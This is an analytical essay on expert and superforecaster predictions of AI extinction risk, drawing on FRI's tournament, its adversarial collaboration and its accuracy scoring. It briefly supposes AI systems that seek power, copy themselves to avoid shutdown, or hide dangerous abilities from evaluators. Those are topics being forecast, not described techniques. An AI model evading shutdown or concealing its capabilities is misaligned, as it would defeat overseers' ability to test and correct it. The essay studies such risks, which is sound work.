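The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% in the tournament, the same as in the survey after they assumed AGI. If they read the survey question literally, AGI would seem to add nothing to the total. It seems more likely that most of them were thinking of extinction caused by AI, since the question had just told them to imagine AGI. Their medians for nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.1%, so including those risks shouldn't have changed the answers much. The stricter threshold would have lowered the answers slightly, because a world with 3,000 survivors no longer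 counted as extinction.

The medians are also noisy because they come from only 23 AI experts. The experts gave 6% for extinction after AGI and 3% after TAI, and it isn't obvious why explosive growth should make extinction less likely. Perhaps some of them took an economy growing by 15% a year as a sign that things had gone well, or perhaps a few people's answers happened to move the median. If the experts had given 3% in both cases, timelines would account for 28% of the gap using AGI. If they had given 6% in both cases, timelines would account for 43% using TAI. The true shares could easily lie anywhere in that region, so the 19% is too uncertain to quote as a measurement.

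### Answers that contradict each other

The survey also repeated the tournament's question about growth above 15% by 2100. TAI by 2070 would be one way for that to happen, so the chance of such growth can't be lower than the chance of TAI. Hadshar reports that it was lower in every group:

| Group | TAI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (n=78) | 3.75% | 3% |
| All experts (n=58) | 16% | 10% |
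| AI experts (n=23) | 15% | 5% |

The superforecasters' answers are close enough that a few careless responses could explain the difference. The AI experts' answers differ by a factor of three in the wrong direction. The experts probably responded more to the label "transformative AI" than to its definition, which would make the 15% partly a forecast of impressive AI, whereas the 5% is a forecast of economic growth.

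The finding above that timelines explain over half of the gap depends on the 15%. If we use the growth answers instead (3% for the superforecasters and 5% for the AI experts), the factor of 3.9 shrinks to 1.7 and timelines explain about a third of the gap. The two groups would also nearly agree on whether AGI would transform the economy, since 3% is about a quarter of 13% and 5% is a quarter of 20%. We have no good way to decide which of the two answers the experts meant.

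FRI also asked participants how strongly they agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years (by the end of 2072). About 38% of the superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 26% gave AGI by 2070 a chance of at least 50%. Among the experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. So some people agreed that AGI would arrive but gave it less than an even chance. The two-year difference between the deadlines can't explain this. Participants seem either to have felt that agreeing with a sentence was less of a commitment than writing down a number, or to have had a looser idea of AGI in mind when they agreed.

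The answers about AGI by 2070 are also lower than we'd expect from the tournament. There, the superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050, so their 13% for AGI by 2070 implies a much stricter standard in the survey. The five AI experts who answered the Bostrom question gave 46% for 2050, while the 23 in the survey gave 20% for 2070.

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts is more stable than the forecasts themselves. Linear interpolation between the Bostrom forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for the superforecasters and 62% for the AI experts in 2070, a ratio of 1.5, the same as in the survey. This is some support for the smaller timeline factor, but it relies on five experts and the assumption that the forecasts rise linearly between those dates.

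*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives an even smaller factor. With the superforecasters' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress, Epoch's model gives a 53% chance of TAI by 2070. With the experts' forecasts it gives 65%, a ratio of 1.2. When FRI asked the two groups directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. The model probably understates their disagreement, because it uses the same assumptions for both groups for all its other inputs. But the result suggests that the groups' views about spending and algorithms don't explain a fourfold difference in the chance of TAI. If the difference is real, it has to come from somewhere else, such as doubts about whether more computation would be enough or whether the economy could grow that fast.

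Many of the survey answers may have come after the release of ChatGPT, which complicates every comparison between the survey and the tournament. Some of the superforecasters' increase from 0.225% to 1% could reflect a few weeks of using ChatGPT rather than the assumption of AGI by 2070. If so, the survey overstates how sensitive their risk estimates were to timelines. If one group tended to answer later than the other, ChatGPT could also have changed the ratio between the two groups' estimates.

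FRI asked the growth question both times, so it provides a weak check on this. The superforecasters' median barely moved, from 2.75% to 3%. The median for all experts fell from 16.9% among the ten survey respondents who had answered the question in the tournament to 10% among the 58 who answered it in the survey. Neither change suggests a surge of excitement about AI. But many people who were impressed by ChatGPT may still have doubted that it would make world GDP grow by 15% in a year, so their view of the risk could have changed without affecting their answers to this question.

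### Whether the same people held both views

Comparing participants within each group, superforecasters and experts, would help show whether the two gaps come from one underlying disagreement. We would want to know whether those who gave early dates for AI also gave higher extinction risks than the rest of their group. Hadshar's posts on the tournament report medians and changes in spread, but no correlation between participants' timelines and their estimates of extinction risk.

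The Forecasting Research Institute has looked at other correlations, such as those between people's forecasts for AI and for other risks, and between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. None of them shows whether Ruth is more worried than Tess.

Anybody with the individual forecasts could calculate the missing correlation, but the tournament's samples are small. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters gave dates for advanced AI, and only nine AI experts did. The usual test of a correlation *r* among *n* people uses this statistic:

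*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With 33 people, *t* has to exceed about 2.04 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so *r* has to be above 0.34 or below −0.34. With nine people, *r* has to be above 0.67 or below −0.67. The survey would be more likely to detect a correlation, because more people answered its questions about AGI by 2070. The last column below gives the approximate chance of a significant result if the true correlation is 0.3.

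| Sample | People | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, date of advanced AI | 33 | 0.34 | 40% |
| AI experts, date of advanced AI | 9 | 0.67 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, survey | 78 | 0.22 | 76% |
| AI experts, survey | 23 | 0.41 | 28% |

So a finding of "no significant correlation" among the nine AI experts would be almost no evidence against a link. Even among the 33 superforecasters, a researcher would miss a moderate correlation more often than not. Analysts would also do better to correlate ranks than raw probabilities, because the extinction forecasts differ by many orders of magnitude and one person at 90% could otherwise determine the result.

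A link between short timelines and high extinction risk would be partly built in, because anyone's estimate of AI extinction by 2100 already includes their chance that dangerous AI arrives by then. The more informative test is whether people with short timelines also give a higher risk assuming dangerous AI arrives. If they do, something beyond arithmetic connects the two views, such as a general belief that AI is very powerful.

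### Twenty-one superforecasters outside the tournament

There is a small set of individual answers that allows both tests, though it comes from outside the XPT. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, 21 superforecasters working alone reviewed Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power. Good Judgment, the company that organised the reviews, listed each person's answers in a spreadsheet. Carlsmith had broken the risk into six steps, and each reviewer gave a probability for every step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

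1. By 2070, developers can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation.
2. They have strong incentives to build them.
3. Making systems that don't seek power in harmful ways is much harder than making ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, of around a trillion dollars or more.
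5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

Each reviewer also gave an overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. The median was 67.5% for the first step and 0.3% for the overall risk. These superforecasters mostly thought such systems would be feasible within five decades but saw little chance of catastrophe.

Estimates of catastrophe varied widely even among reviewers with the same timeline. Five reviewers gave the systems a 90% chance of being feasible by 2070, and they put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, 7.7%, 0.2%, 0.1% and, in one case, "20% or around 0%". A reviewer who gave the systems only a 5% chance of being feasible by then also put the risk at 0.1%.

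Eighteen of the 21 gave the overall risk as a single number. Among them, the rank correlation between the first step and the overall risk is about 0.37. People who expected the systems sooner tended to be more worried, but with 18 people a correlation must exceed roughly 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level. The data are consistent with anything from a slight negative correlation to a strong positive one.

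Part of that 0.37 is built in, because feasibility by 2070 is the first of the six steps to catastrophe. We can remove this part by multiplying each person's answers to the other five steps, which gives their estimate of the risk if the systems are feasible. Twenty people gave enough numbers for this. The rank correlation between their timelines and this conditional risk is about −0.06, practically zero.

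The answers to the separate steps don't always multiply to the overall risk that the reviewer gave, so neither calculation captures exactly what people believed. One reviewer's steps imply a risk of about 0.4%, for instance, against an overall answer of 15%. (Another gave two sets of answers for two definitions, and the spreadsheet averages them.)

Expertise didn't produce the XPT's pattern here either. The ten reviewers whom Good Judgment labelled as AI experts gave the first step a median probability of 75%, compared with 60% for the other eleven. But their median for existential catastrophe was about 0.15%, lower than the 0.35% among the eight non-experts who gave a single number. These groups are tiny, and all the members were superforecasters. Still, the reviewers who knew more about AI expected it sooner without being more worried about it, as we'd sometimes expect if the two views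 are largely separate.

Good Judgment later moved the questions to a shared platform where superforecasters could challenge each other. By May 2023, the median had risen to 80% for the first step and 1% for existential catastrophe. But their estimates for some of the later steps fell, including the chance that humanity would permanently lose control, which dropped from 13.5% to 5%. More superforecasters had joined and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, so the two increases don't show that any individual became more worried because of an earlier timeline.

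The correlation of −0.06 is the most direct evidence available on whether superforecasters with short timelines also thought AI was more dangerous once it existed. It comes from only 20 people, so the true figure could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.4. Using the answers of the 78 superforecasters in FRI's survey would halve that range.

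## April and May 2023: a smaller debate searches for the source of the disagreement

Months of debate in the XPT barely narrowed the gap on AI extinction, and the tournament did not show why. In April and May 2023, FRI tried to find out through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks on this one dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, reports the results.

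### Choosing people who disagreed

FRI picked 11 sceptics from the XPT participants who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, written good rationales and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them. Several had strong public records of short-run forecasting.

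FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some worked extra hours unpaid. The median sceptic worked 80 hours. The median concerned participant worked 31, well below the 50 to 100 hours that Karger later recalled. The sceptics had more to do because they read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this might be humanity's most important century, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts.

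The two sides argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, each person summarised the other's position, and then the pair looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their views. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour.

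### How far each side moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition was broader than the one in the XPT's extinction question, which required the population to fall below 5,000.

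| Median forecast | Start | End | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167, which on a log scale is only about 7% of the way to agreement.

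Much of this movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that, in the months after GPT-4 came out, governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of these three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Aumann's theorem implies this kind of adjustment, but few others did anything similar.

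Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned side. The sceptics' doubts about whether AI could reach the last survivors therefore explain some of the gap over extinction, but the medians still differ 32-fold when the question doesn't require everyone to die.

### Both sides expected powerful AI by 2100

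The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the concerned side gave it 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists.

If the sceptics were less worried because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, they should have given its arrival a much lower probability than the concerned did. Dividing each group's final median for catastrophe by its median for powerful AI puts the rough risk of catastrophe, if such AI arrives, at 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. The ratio between them stays at about 170, so disagreement about whether powerful AI arrives by 2100 explains none of the gap.

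Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive could still explain some of the disagreement about risk, because "by 2100" covers both 2035 and 2095. Participants were not asked for the year of arrival, but their answers to two other questions suggest that the sides expected change at very different speeds. The concerned side gave a 43% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave a 2% chance. Participants also forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned side and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

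The 405-year difference does not clearly show that timelines drive the risk gap, because the question mixes the timing of AI progress with its danger. An AI with that much power over humanity would already be close to a possible catastrophe, and someone who thinks people will keep AI under control will give a late date for that reason.

The sceptics expected such a long delay after powerful AI for several reasons. They repeated points from the XPT about self-driving cars and scarce training data, and thought robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Subtracting these figures from each group's probability of powerful AI by 2100 leaves about a 70% chance of widely deployed powerful AI for the sceptics and 84% for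 the concerned. The ratio between the two is only 1.2, which accounts for about 4% of the gap in risk on a log scale.

### Fast growth as a good or bad sign

Across all 22 people, forecasts of growth above 15% by 2070 correlated at 0.72 with forecasts of catastrophe. Most of this correlation comes from the way FRI chose the groups, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people with short timelines see more danger. Even if growth and risk were unrelated within each group, the distance between the groups' averages would produce a correlation of roughly 0.6. (This assumes a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points in the concerned side's growth forecasts, which ranged from 15% to 75%.) A correlation of about 0.3 within the concerned group would be enough to raise the total to 0.72, and that could easily be chance among 11 people.

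Participants disagreed about whether fast growth would be a bad sign. Ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. The concerned side split six to five, with the majority saying growth would lower their estimate.

Two concerned participants, whom the researchers call Vincent and Stella, show why. Vincent put catastrophe at 60% with such growth and 14% without it, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy probably has a lot in common with AI that can destroy the world. Stella put it at 1% with growth and 20% without. The question excluded production by AI outside human control, so Stella thought such growth would be a sign that people had learned to control very capable systems. Shortening everyone's timelines therefore wouldn't move all their risk estimates in the same direction.

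### Longer horizons and other harms

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes. In the resulting survey, a bad outcome meant extinction through AI, a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level, or very low human well-being. Very low well-being was defined as a median score below 4 out of 10 across countries. The median country had recently scored 5.7.

| When AI causes a bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
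|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole millennium, the sceptics gave bad outcomes a 30% chance and the concerned side gave them 40%. The concerned side expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the full period. Some sceptics objected to being called sceptics, since they regarded even a 1% risk as alarmingly high.

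The two totals may be close because they cover different disasters. These are the medians for each outcome by 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Population falls by more than half | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being, mainly through misuse | 4% | 2% |
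| Very low well-being, mainly without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |

Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the total for the concerned side and less than 1% for the sceptics, who mostly feared that AI would make life miserable, for example by helping a government run a surveillance state. FRI didn't ask for the same breakdown over 1,000 years, so we don't know whether the sceptics thought extinction would become much more likely after 2100 or expected more ways for life to get worse.

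### Putting a number on a crux

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and has to matter if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a measure called value of information, which is the improvement a forecaster expects in their own score on the main question from learning the answer to the crux. If *p* is the forecast now and *q* is the forecast after learning the answer, the gain from that answer is:

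gain = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is.

In the researchers' example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if it does. Her two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, so she must lower it to 15.7% if AI doesn't do this. With logarithms to base 10, the gain from learning the answer is 0.00797 if it's yes and 0.00267 if it's no. The expected value of learning the answer is therefore 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

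That number is hard to interpret without comparing it with the most she could learn. From the answer to a perfect question, she would know for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For someone at 20%, such a question has a value of 0.217. Alice's crux has about 2% of that value, which made it comparable to the better questions in the study.

Even a question about a dramatic event has no value if the answer wouldn't change the forecaster's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a repository of the study's data and code, gives the example of Eve, a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would be behind many of the costliest cyberattacks by 2030 and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. If both happened, Eve would still put the chance of catastrophe at 3%.

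### What the best cruxes would settle

These were some of the strongest cruxes for 2030, with medians for the side in question. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Crux | Side | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 1.15% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.90% |
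| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% |
| METR or a similar group finds the same three abilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 1.35% |

Each side's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The researchers' opinions had no value for the median sceptic. Several popular topics, such as whether US growth would average 4% or the government would require testing of AI systems, had no value for the median person on either side.

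The METR question did the most to bring the sides together. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. But if the answer were yes, eight of the concerned participants would become more worried and three would become less worried. One of the three would lower their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to have these abilities would hide them, so an AI that showed them openly would probably be safe.

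The researchers used the pair with the median result to estimate how much of the gap the question would close. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Yael would raise this forecast to 30.5% if METR found the three abilities and lower it to 19.4% if it did not. Blake's forecast would barely change, so the gap would widen to about 30 points if METR found the abilities and narrow to about 19 if it did not.

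Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, and calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement by 5.35% on average. They converted this to 1.2 percentage points, though weighting the two gaps directly gives about 1.0.

Even this small reduction depends on Yael being too pessimistic about the METR result, because it uses the combined estimate of 22% rather than Yael's 31.5%. At 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible forecasts average out to the current one.

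Other cruxes might add to this, but the researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once. Each participant's own best question was worth more than the group results suggest, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. The best questions differed so much between participants that no single event by 2030 looked likely to settle the argument.

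### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two sides had misunderstood each other. They thought not, since each side could list most of the other's main arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned side's views left out the first claim on that side's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

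The sceptics tended to treat extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely steps. If it takes five independent steps, each 30% likely, the chance of all five is 0.24%. Many concerned participants applied the same reasoning to survival. If that takes three independent successes, each 90% likely, the chance that at least one fails is 27%. Neither calculation depends on when powerful AI arrives, yet their results differ by about as much as the two groups' forecasts did.

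The researchers found that expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement, and they attributed more of it to expectations about the longer run. The sides differed on how soon AI would surpass people at everything that matters, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. Only the first of these differences is about timelines, so the others would remain even if everyone agreed on a date.

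They also suspected a deeper difference in worldview. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly. The concerned side thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI, and pointed out that many large mammals had died out after humans arrived. One forum commenter objected that the study couldn't show a general difference in worldview because it covered only AI. The commenter argued that people might accept long theoretical arguments about AI because they already believe the conclusion, and reject similar arguments about other subjects.

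### Objections to the wording

The definition of existential catastrophe drew the most detailed criticism on the forum. One commenter expected AI takeover to be the main danger but thought the definition covered only about a quarter of such catastrophes. Like the XPT's extinction question, it excluded takeovers in which enough people survived, provided the economy didn't collapse. The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find workable criteria. They added that the concerned advisers they consulted had thought this one captured enough of the risk.

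The same commenter asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served them well, or gradually merged with machines. The researchers agreed that their question was "highly imperfect" and covered good outcomes as well as bad ones. This is another reason not to read 2045 and 2450 as the two sides' forecasts of when disaster would happen.

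The METR crux had a similar problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong asked what it meant for an AI to avoid being deactivated. The AI might only have to rent space from several cloud providers and restart any copy that someone deleted, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder. If the two sides imagined different tasks, some of the gap between the sceptics' 1% and the concerned side's 25% came from the wording.

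### What 22 people can tell us

FRI chose participants with extreme views, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart superforecasters and AI experts are in general. The concerned group began at 25%, while the median AI expert in the XPT had said 3%. The sceptics were also below the median superforecaster, even though their question covered a wider event.

Forum commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One, a forecaster who had taken part in the XPT, thought that if careful people study an argument for weeks and remain unconvinced, the argument probably isn't very strong. A concerned participant replied that FRI had picked these people for their scepticism. The forecaster answered that the XPT's superforecasters, who had not been chosen for that reason, hadn't moved much either. This gives the forecaster's argument some support, but the XPT's debate was much less intensive,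 so neither study shows how 80 hours of work would affect a typical superforecaster's views.

The answers about cruxes are less reliable than the main forecasts. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, their median forecast of the risk if it did was 37%. When they spent an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast without any disaster. The groups were so small that a few different participants could have changed the order of most cruxes.

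People may also be poor at predicting what would change their minds. The concerned side expected new AI policies to barely change its forecasts, but three of its members became noticeably less worried during the study because governments and the public had started to take notice.

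## September 2025: the first forecasts are scored

Neither the tournament nor the 2023 debate got the two sides to agree, but by mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (Each date within a question is probably counted separately in the 172, since Clancy counted 59 questions.) The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

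These scores show whether one group was better at forecasting the first three years, and whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. We can't use them to determine who is right about extinction by 2100.

### Comparing people, crowds and simple rules

Averaging raw errors across these questions would make no sense, because some are in dollars per kilogram and others in percentage points or years. FRI therefore reported accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how far someone is from the typical participant relative to how much participants vary:

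standardised accuracy = (person's accuracy − median participant's accuracy) / standard deviation of accuracy

Suppose the typical participant misses the price of hydrogen by $3, and the standard deviation of these misses is $1. Someone who misses by $2 is one standard deviation better than typical. We can average that with the same person's standardized score for forecasting an AI benchmark, even though the two questions use different units.

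On this scale, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which wasn't statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th percentile and the 57th. The educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

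FRI also compared the participants' forecasts with those from two rules that need no judgment. The first is to forecast no change, and the second is to extend the current trend. If a technology cost $10 in 2020 and $9 in 2022, the first rule gives $9 for 2024 and the second gives $8. For a rare event such as a nuclear attack, the first rule means forecasting that it won't happen.

Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change", and it didn't beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about slow-moving quantities that continued as before.

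This makes the overall scores a poor guide to who understands AI. A rule that always forecasts "no change" would also put the probability of human extinction at zero every year, and that forecast would score perfectly in every year before an extinction.

### AI beat the forecasts

Both groups underestimated AI. Three of the questions asked how well AI systems would do on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

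| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but their record isn't good either. If we read these figures as the chance of progress at least this fast, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many unrelated questions, because outcomes should exceed their expectations about as often as they fall short. The experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%.

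Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH, where the true result was far into the upper tail of their forecasts. The XPT participants could have learned from the first of those misses, though many still expected a slowdown. Steinhardt's experiment and the XPT aren't fully independent evidence, because both included MATH and the same wave of language models produced the surprises.

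The groups were closer on these questions than on extinction, where the experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, across the tournament, participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its risks, although the AI experts expected some milestones a little earlier and thought large long-term effects were more likely.

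### Why the experts' lead disappeared

The experts gave the AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, yet the two groups tied overall. Part of the reason is that the AI results came from only four of the 38 questions. If the experts had been half a standard deviation better on each of those four and equal on the other 34, their average lead across all 38 would have been about 0.05 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck.

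Climate technology also worked against the experts. Both groups expected too much of it, and the climate specialists were further off than the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these were the median forecasts for 2024:

| Technology in 2024 | Superforecasters | Climate experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
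| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much.

Specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about how fast it will improve. If so, the AI experts' better record came partly from a general optimism that happened to be right about AI.

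The comparison of hydrogen forecasts undermines any general rule that we should trust specialists over superforecasters about progress in the specialists' own field. But a climate specialist's mistake about electrolysers is a weak reason to doubt an AI researcher on language models, because the two have different knowledge.

### Accuracy and fear of the long run

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. If the most accurate people on questions about 2024 also gave low estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, that would be some reason to believe the low estimates, and the same would be true of high estimates.

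The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of risk by 2100. It sorted them into four equal groups by accuracy and compared each group's median estimates. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each long-run risk estimate. FRI reports that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. Participants who had done well so far were not consistently more or less worried than those who had done badly.

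On the tournament's short-run questions, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, and among all participants, better forecasters didn't tend to give lower estimates of risk. This weakens the common argument that we should prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% because they have proved to be better at forecasting.

It would be a mistake to conclude that skill has nothing to do with judging extinction risk, however, because the accuracy scores are noisy. The organisers gave each participant only a random share of the short-run questions, and only some of those have resolved. Luck on a few questions could therefore move someone from the top quarter to the bottom. Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero:

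observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill instead of luck. If it were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as only 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and with fewer people it has to be larger. So the result counts against a strong link but is compatible with a moderate one in either direction.

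The accuracy scores also cover every subject, so someone could be in the top quarter because they expected little from hydrogen and no nuclear attacks, while getting AI badly wrong. It would be more useful to compare accuracy on the AI questions alone with estimates of AI risk, separately for superforecasters and experts. Experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes and to extinction, so combining the groups would produce a positive correlation between accuracy and estimated risk even if the two were unrelated within each group.

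Even a clear correlation would not show that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to distant ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody can check forecasters' calibration on AGI directly, since it is a single event that hasn't happened. The review recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and tracking how well machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets each do. Weighting people by such records improves short-range forecasts, but the review calls extending the method to long horizons an open problem, and the XPT's near-zero correlations illustrate why.

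### How much the AI record should count

A defender of the experts would say that overall accuracy is irrelevant because the dispute is about AI, and the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters did to what happened on all four AI questions. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the experts as a whole also came closer on the cost of the largest training run. Many superforecasters had argued that recent progress was mostly hype or would soon slow down. If that belief, which proved wrong, also kept their extinction forecasts low, they should raise those forecasts.

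We can estimate how strong this evidence is by treating each group's forecasts as a theory of AI progress and asking how much better the experts' theory predicted the results. For one question, the answer is the ratio in the table above. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The four results would favour the experts' theory by 65 to 1, which is strong evidence, if they were independent, but they clearly weren't. Two of the four are about mathematics, and better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks. A forecaster who underestimated those models was likely to miss several questions. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the evidence is closer to the typical ratio for one question, about 2.8 to 1.

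The difference matters a lot for someone deciding whom to believe. Suppose a reader begins with a 10% chance that the AI experts' view is the right one and 90% that the superforecasters' is. Weighting the two medians for extinction by 2100 accordingly gives 0.64%. Here is what happens to that estimate under different assumptions:

| How the reader treats the four results | Weight on experts | Extinction by 2100 |
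|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 10% | 0.64% |
| One surprise (2.8 to 1) | 24% | 1.0% |
| Four independent surprises (65 to 1) | 88% | 2.7% |

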